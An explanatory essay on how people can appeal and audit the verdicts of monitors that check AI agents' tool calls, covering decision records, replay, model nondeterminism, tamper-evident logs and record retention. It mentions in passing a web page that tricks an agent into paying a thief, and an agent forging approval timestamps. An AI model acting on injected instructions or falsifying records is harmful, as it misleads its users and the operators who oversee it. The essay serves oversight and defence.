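People have no legal right to appeal most AI decisions. US proposals for regulating AI have focused on rules for systems as a whole, such as tests before release. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also be able to contest decisions about them, under a right modelled on due process, the principle that the government must give people a fair procedure before it takes something from them. They compare possible designs by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and whether it guarantees only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. GDPR Article 22 is a broad standard. It gives people a chance to contest a decision but doesn't specify how a company must hear the case or what would make the person win.

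An individual appeal can bring in facts that no test before release could contain, such as the bank's notice of a bounced payment. An appeal may also help people who never appealed. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in government, argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. This is especially plausible when many verdicts are based on the same history.

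The labor required is a serious objection. If a person had spent five minutes on each of those 165 million complaints, the work would have taken 13.75 million hours, or about 8,600 people working full-time for a year. A monitor that checks every tool call could generate far more disputes than a platform that checks posts, and most would be about trivial refusals.

That is a reason to match the review to the stakes. US courts do something similar in due process cases, weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Under that approach, a closed account would merit a human hearing, while a delayed calendar invitation might merit only an automatic recheck of the log.

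Delay is harder to deal with. If an appeal suspends the refusal, an attacker can get a harmful action through just by appealing. If the refusal stands during the appeal, an honest user may win only after their deadline has passed.

People can also abuse appeals by filing many of them to learn where a threshold lies or to wear down the reviewers. An AI agent makes this easier because it can write thousands of plausible complaints in an hour. The DSA lets platforms warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded complaints, and then suspend the handling of their complaints. An operator could also limit how many appeals a user may have open at once. Both measures would use the user's history, so they could also be based on a mistake.

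None of this helps much if someone thinks the rule itself is wrong, since few people will challenge a whole policy over one blocked email. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Suppliers whose instalments are repeatedly held up would have a better chance of changing the cap together than alone, and could show a pattern that isn't visible in a single refusal.

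### Who may appeal for an agent, and how fast

A user should be able to appeal any refusal of their agent's actions. The agent can help by collecting records and drafting the appeal. But a prompt injection may be controlling the agent, so the reviewer should check what it reports against records that the agent can't alter, such as the bank's.

People outside the session also need a way to contest the monitor's verdicts. The supplier is waiting for money because of a session it knows nothing about, and someone harmed by an action the monitor allowed can't appeal a refusal, because there wasn't one. The DSA offers a model, because people who report illegal content can use the platform's complaint system if the platform decides to leave the content up.

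When teams share a history, one team can be blocked because of an error in another team's record. Suppose two teams share a budget, and the monitor blocks one of them because it counted the other's payment twice. The blocked team has reason to appeal, but the bank statement that would show the error belongs to the other team, which has no reason to complain. Anyone should therefore be able to challenge the record of an event used in a verdict against them, even if someone else caused the event and only the reviewer may see the details.

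Legal deadlines are too long to be much help to an agent in the middle of a task. A company normally has a month to answer a GDPR request for information, and an outside body normally has 90 days to decide a dispute under the DSA. If the supplier's instalment is due at five o'clock today, the user needs an answer before then.

The operator can let code handle the simplest disputes. If the bank's system confirms that the second payment bounced, the monitor can correct the total and recheck the instalment in seconds. A dispute over whether an event should count needs a person, who can approve only the refused transfer, as in Kravchenko and colleagues' system. A slower review can then decide whether to remove the event and lift the other refusals that relied on it.

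The operator on duty may have to act before the facts are clear. Suppose delaying a $2,000 payment costs $50, and paying a thief would lose the full amount. Releasing the money makes sense if the chance of theft is below 2.5%, because the expected loss is then less than $50. If the bank could recall the payment, the operator could accept a higher chance of theft.

Sometimes nobody will be available before five o'clock, so the operator has to decide in advance what to do in that case. For a payment, the safest choice is usually to hold it, tell the supplier whom to call, and pay the $50 if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

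## What must be recorded so that a verdict can be reproduced?

To settle most appeals, a reviewer must rely on what the operator stored when the monitor reached its verdict. If the monitor is a coded rule, a short record is enough to recompute the verdict. If it is a language model, a second run can give a different answer even when the operator has stored every word the model read, partly because the answer can depend on how busy the server was.

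### The decision record

For the third instalment under the $5,000 cap, in a version where a manager later lets the payment through, the decision record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who and where | agent, user and session identifiers |
| Proposed action | pay $2,000 to the supplier, with the account number and all other arguments |
| Earlier events, in order | $2,000 payment completed at 10:02:11; $2,000 payment completed at 10:09:40 |
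| Outside facts looked up | none |
| Monitor state before | total of $4,000 |
| Rule version | version 7: refuse if the total plus the amount exceeds $5,000 |
| Model version and settings | no model used |
| Exact text shown to the model | no model used |
| Output | refuse, at 10:14:05, under the cap |
| Monitor state after | total of $4,000 |
| Human override | finance manager approved this payment at 10:31, citing the contract |

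The recorded rule version has to include the code that updates the total as well as the limit. A cap that adds up the amounts in requests and one that adds up the amounts in responses can both be written as "$5,000 per session" but give different verdicts.

The record must include each value the monitor received from an outside source, not just a note that it looked something up, because the source can change. When Agent-C blocked a refund to PayPal, it relied on the payment method in the shop's order database. If someone edits that order the next day, a replay against the live database could allow the refund.

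The output should identify the rule that determined the verdict. AWS gives operators a flag showing that its engine evaluated the history-dependent rules for a request, but warns that the flag doesn't indicate whether any of them matched or determined the decision.

The operator should record an override as a new entry and keep the original refusal. If the manager's approval overwrote the refusal, nobody could later count how often the cap had blocked payments the company owed. The operator also needs records of allowed actions, because later verdicts depend on them and because a person harmed by an allowed payment would otherwise have no entry to look up.

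### Replaying the refused transfer

To check the refusal, an auditor starts the total at zero, adds the two completed payments and gets $4,000. Adding the requested $2,000 gives $6,000, which is over the cap, so the replay ends in "refuse" and matches the record.

Now suppose the second payment bounced, and the bank's notice reached the monitor in the same minute as the third request. Suppose also that the operator had recorded times only to the minute, not to the second as above.

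| Order of events at 10:14 | Total before the request | Verdict on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Bounce notice, then request | $2,000 | allow |
| Request, then bounce notice | $4,000 | refuse |

Both orders fit this coarser record. The auditor can't tell whether the monitor ignored the notice or hadn't received it yet, and so can't check the refusal even though no event is missing. AWS's engine can supply the exact nanosecond timestamp it used to order a request, but only if operators turn on tracing.

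The record should include both when the bank issued the notice and when the monitor received it. If the bank issued it at 10:13:50 and the monitor received it at 10:14:20, a monitor that refused a request at 10:14:05 followed its rule on the information it had, even though the money had already come back. An auditor testing the software needs the time the monitor received the notice, and a user arguing that the refusal was unfair needs the time the bank issued it.

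A missing summary can also keep an auditor from finding the cause of a wrong verdict. Suppose a language model monitors a session by reading a short summary: "The user asked for one payment to the supplier. The agent has made two." The model refuses the third payment. The operator keeps the full transcript but not the summary. When the auditor generates a new summary, it correctly mentions three instalments, and the model allows the payment. The auditor can't tell from the transcript whether the original summary was wrong or the model misjudged an accurate one, and those faults need different repairs. Rolling summaries often lost a rule in Santos-Grueiro's simulations, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

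Keeping the exact text the monitor read needn't take much space. If a session has 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each and the monitor rereads everything at every step, saving its input separately each time takes about 5 million tokens, while the transcript is 100,000. The operator can store the transcript once and record, for each check, which steps the monitor read and what instructions it was given. Summaries and shortened passages need to be stored separately.

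### Replaying, rerunning and preserving

| What the auditor does | What a matching result shows | What a different result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replays a coded rule on the stored inputs | the verdict follows from the record | the record or the software is faulty |
| Reruns a model on the stored text | the model can give this verdict again | possibly nothing, since models vary |
| Reads the model's stored output | nothing beyond what the model wrote | no second result to compare |

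An operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't control the hardware or the other requests on the server, and the provider may later retire the model. If that happens, only the stored text and output are left. A human reviewer can still read the text the model was given and decide whether the refusal was right, which is what the blocked user wants to know, but this doesn't reproduce the verdict.

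If a rerun disagrees with the original, it makes sense to run the model many more times. A refusal that recurs in 98 of 100 runs probably reflects something in the text, but one that recurs in only 55 was close to a coin toss. The user can fairly complain about that, whether or not the payment should have been refused.

### Why a model varies at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Even then, the same text often produces different answers, though in theory it shouldn't.

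*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when it was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, and the result is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last ones.

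According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the additions varies with the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The lab rejects the common explanation, that a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and some happen to finish first, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. To add four numbers for a single request, the chip may split the work in two and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When four requests keep the chip busy, it adds each request's numbers one after another. The totals can differ slightly, and if two tokens are nearly tied, that difference decides which one the model picks.

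A monitor's verdict can depend on how many requests from other users the server was handling at the time, though not on the text of those requests. No log of the agent's session could contain that number. Fixing the random seed doesn't help either. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random choice of tokens, not the numerical differences caused by server load.

Besides batching, results can vary because servers save their calculations for the start of a text and reuse them when the next request begins the same way, as an agent's growing transcript does at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, in 80 simulated tool-using tasks. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations tested. With it on, the model Qwen2.5-7B took a different course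 in 37.4% of tasks at ordinary precision, and in 82.5% when compressed to about four bits per weight. Restoring the saved state made each method repeat exactly, though the two methods still disagreed. Restoring it took some care because one server's command for erasing the saved state returned a success message without erasing anything.

These percentages overstate the risk for a monitor that gives a one-word verdict, because an agent's task involves many tokens and tool calls, and one changed token can change everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but substantially affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. A monitor that gives "refuse" a probability of 99% will almost certainly refuse again, while one that gives it 51% may not. Where the software reports this probability, the operator should store it with the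 verdict. A monitor that writes several paragraphs of reasoning first has more chances to diverge before it reaches its answer.

*Same Request, Different Answer* also tested a separate set of single-question maths problems. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. An operator who tracks only accuracy would miss such changes, but a user whose payment got the wrong verdict because of one would notice.

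### What identical answers cost

Engineers can remove the batch effect by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical, but a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

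The slowdown can also affect people who didn't ask for identical answers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together at a combined 931 tokens a second. When one of them required a repeatable answer, the server had to use the slower method for all 11, and the speed fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text the fast way, rechecks it in fixed-size pieces and redoes any part that doesn't match. More than half of the requests needed nothing redone. Only requests that need repeatable answers are checked, and they list auditing among the uses.

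Zhao and colleagues instead process each new prompt alone and then fill the batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. In one measurement with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition and 32.6 with their method. Their guarantee holds only if the hardware, software version, number format and division of the model across chips all stay the same, so a decision record has to include all four.

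An auditor who reruns the model under strict conditions will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the monitor originally gave when the server was busy. For its verdicts to be reproducible, the operator has to run the monitor under those conditions from the start. For most low-stakes checks, that is probably not worth losing a third of the server's speed, and a coded rule is just as reproducible with very little computation.

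### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator who loses an appeal might be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data in any way almost certainly changes the code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the second payment from $2,000 to $200, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the third entry. The tool-call monitor in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) uses this method and also signs each entry with a secret key. It logs human reviews as well as its own verdicts.

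Someone with the secret key can still rewrite every entry in the chain from the second payment onwards and sign them all again. The chain also doesn't show whether someone has cut off the last ten entries. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, who can later confirm what the log contained at that time.

Even an unaltered chain proves little about what actually happened. *Proof of Process* (2026), a draft posted by the internet standards body IETF, notes that signatures prove possession of a key and timestamps prove that something existed at a certain time. If the monitor logged the second payment as completed and never received the bounce notice, the chain would be intact but still contain the wrong total of $4,000.

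The log may also be incomplete. Yuan and colleagues say their system doesn't cover calls an agent makes outside the software they modified. Similarly, when requests to AWS's AgentCore pass through a company's own servers, its history-dependent rules don't apply to what follows unless those servers forward a particular identity token. An auditor looking for missing payments should therefore compare the log with the bank's records.

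Dogwood's developers attach conditions to their language, and InfoQ reports these from Dogwood's public code repository. For each one, the right-hand column gives an example of what could happen if an operator failed to meet it.

| Condition | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Trusted timestamps | an agent makes yesterday's approval look an hour old |
| Authenticated events | an attacker adds an approval that nobody gave |
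| Consistent names for actions and fields | after a tool's name changes, the cap stops counting its earlier payments |
| Durable storage | a restart sets the total back to zero |
| Logged decisions | nobody can check a refusal |
| Separate histories for separate customers | one customer's payments use up another's cap |
| A retention policy | sensitive details pile up for years |

These conditions protect verdicts as well as later audits, because the monitor and the auditor read the same history. The released interpreter for Dogwood is meant for exploring and testing the language, not for live authorisation. An auditor could use it to recompute a verdict without relying on AWS's service, provided the interpreter and the service behave the same way.

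Researchers have studied this kind of upkeep less than memory itself. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or giving it up, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They describe the collection as a map of the field and not a full census.

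### Testing a new rule on old sessions

Stored sessions also let an operator test a rule before anyone depends on it. The danger in any change is regression, in which a rule that fixes one mistake overturns verdicts that were already right. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, define it precisely. Let *C* be a set of stored events *e*, each with its correct verdict *y*, that the old policy decided correctly. The regressions of a new policy π are

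Reg(π) = {(e, y) ∈ C : π(e) ≠ y}

Suppose a web page tricked an agent into paying a thief, and the operator is considering two new rules. One would block any payment after the agent has opened a web page. The other would block a payment only if the account number came from a web page.

| Stored session | Correct verdict | Old rule | After any web page | Account number from a web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
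| A page tells the agent to pay a thief | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse |
| The agent checks a supplier's address online, then pays the account the user gave | allow | allow | refuse | allow |
| The agent pays without going online | allow | allow | allow | allow |

Both rules correct the verdict on the first session, but the broader one makes the verdict on the second wrong. If only the first session were recorded, the rules would look equally good.

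In VEPA, a language model proposes changes to the rules and ordinary code tests them on the stored cases. The code rejects any policy in which two rules give opposite verdicts on the same event, but it only weighs regressions against the number of failures repaired, so an update may still overturn some correct verdicts. An accepted rule takes effect only once enough evidence supports it, and stops applying if later feedback contradicts it. Another language model first converts each event into fixed fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. The verdict is repeatable only from the converted event, so the operator should store that event along with the original text.

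For history-dependent rules, the operator has to store whole sessions in order, because the record of a single payment doesn't show whether a web page came before it. AWS ends sessions when the rules change, so each session runs under a single version, which makes such tests cleaner. As with trial mode, the recording is no longer a reliable guide after the first changed verdict.

A model-based monitor adds its own noise. If its verdicts differ on 2% of sessions between two identical runs, a test of a new rule on 1,000 sessions will show about 20 changes that the rule did not cause. The operator can measure this noise by running the old version twice before trying the new one.

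### How long to keep the records

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Most monitors of tool calls fall outside that list.

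The Act requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works, but it doesn't require enough detail to reproduce a verdict. It lists minimum contents, such as the period of use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. A company could comply without storing a summary that its monitor read.

Six months may also be too short. If a strike lasts a year, the operator needs to keep the record behind it for at least that long, plus the time it takes to decide an appeal. A sensible period runs from the verdict until the user can no longer contest it and the operator can no longer count it against them.

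Under the GDPR, however, an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs, for no longer than it needs it, and people can ask it to erase their data. The organisation can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims. A person who wants to appeal can also ask the organisation to keep the records but stop using them for other purposes. Someone with a pending dispute should probably make that request before asking it to erase anything.

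Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, so to allow erasure the operator can store the contents separately and chain only their hashes. Someone could still recover a short erased entry, such as "$2,000 to Ana", by hashing a guess and comparing the result with the stored hash. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes that value together with the contents.

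Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it, but a monitor sometimes needs to keep conclusions drawn from a deleted event. If a hospital deletes the log entry showing that an agent opened a patient's chart, the resulting ban on calling outside services should stay until the patient's details are gone from the agent's notes too.

The case for keeping a conclusion after its evidence is deleted is weaker when the conclusion supports a penalty. Suppose an operator closed an account over three strikes and has since deleted the events behind them. Neither the operator nor the user can now show whether the strikes were justified. The operator chose how long to keep the records, so it should bear that uncertainty and stop counting the strikes, unless an independent review had already confirmed them. This gives a guilty user a reason to request erasure, but the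 exception for legal claims lets the operator keep the evidence while a dispute is still likely.

### Full transcripts or only the state

The operator can limit the conflict with privacy by storing less in the first place. For the transfer cap, the choices compare as follows:

| What the operator keeps | Recompute the refusal? | Find a bounced payment? | Test new rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total before the request | yes | no | only different limits on the same total |
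| Each payment, with its amount, payee, time and result | yes | yes, by comparison with the bank's records | rules about payments |
| The full transcript | yes, if it includes every payment result | yes, by the same comparison | most rules |

An auditor who has only the total can confirm that $4,000 plus $2,000 exceeds $5,000 but has to trust that the $4,000 is right. The list of payments lets the auditor check that figure, and the bank already has most of those details. The transcript adds the user's emails, the web pages and whatever else the agent read, none of which affects the cap. But only the transcript could show where an account number came from, which the operator needed for the better of the two rules about web pages.

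The list of relevant events is usually the best basis for appealing a verdict made by a coded rule. When the monitor is a model that read the whole session, users can contest a refusal only if the operator has stored the whole session, which means keeping far more personal data.

Testing new rules requires some full transcripts in either case, but not everyone's. The operator could keep a random sample for a limited time, with names and account numbers replaced by consistent substitutes so that rules comparing them still work. The sample has to include ordinary sessions in which the monitor refused nothing. An operator who saves only incidents can check whether a new rule would have stopped them, but not how much legitimate work it would block.
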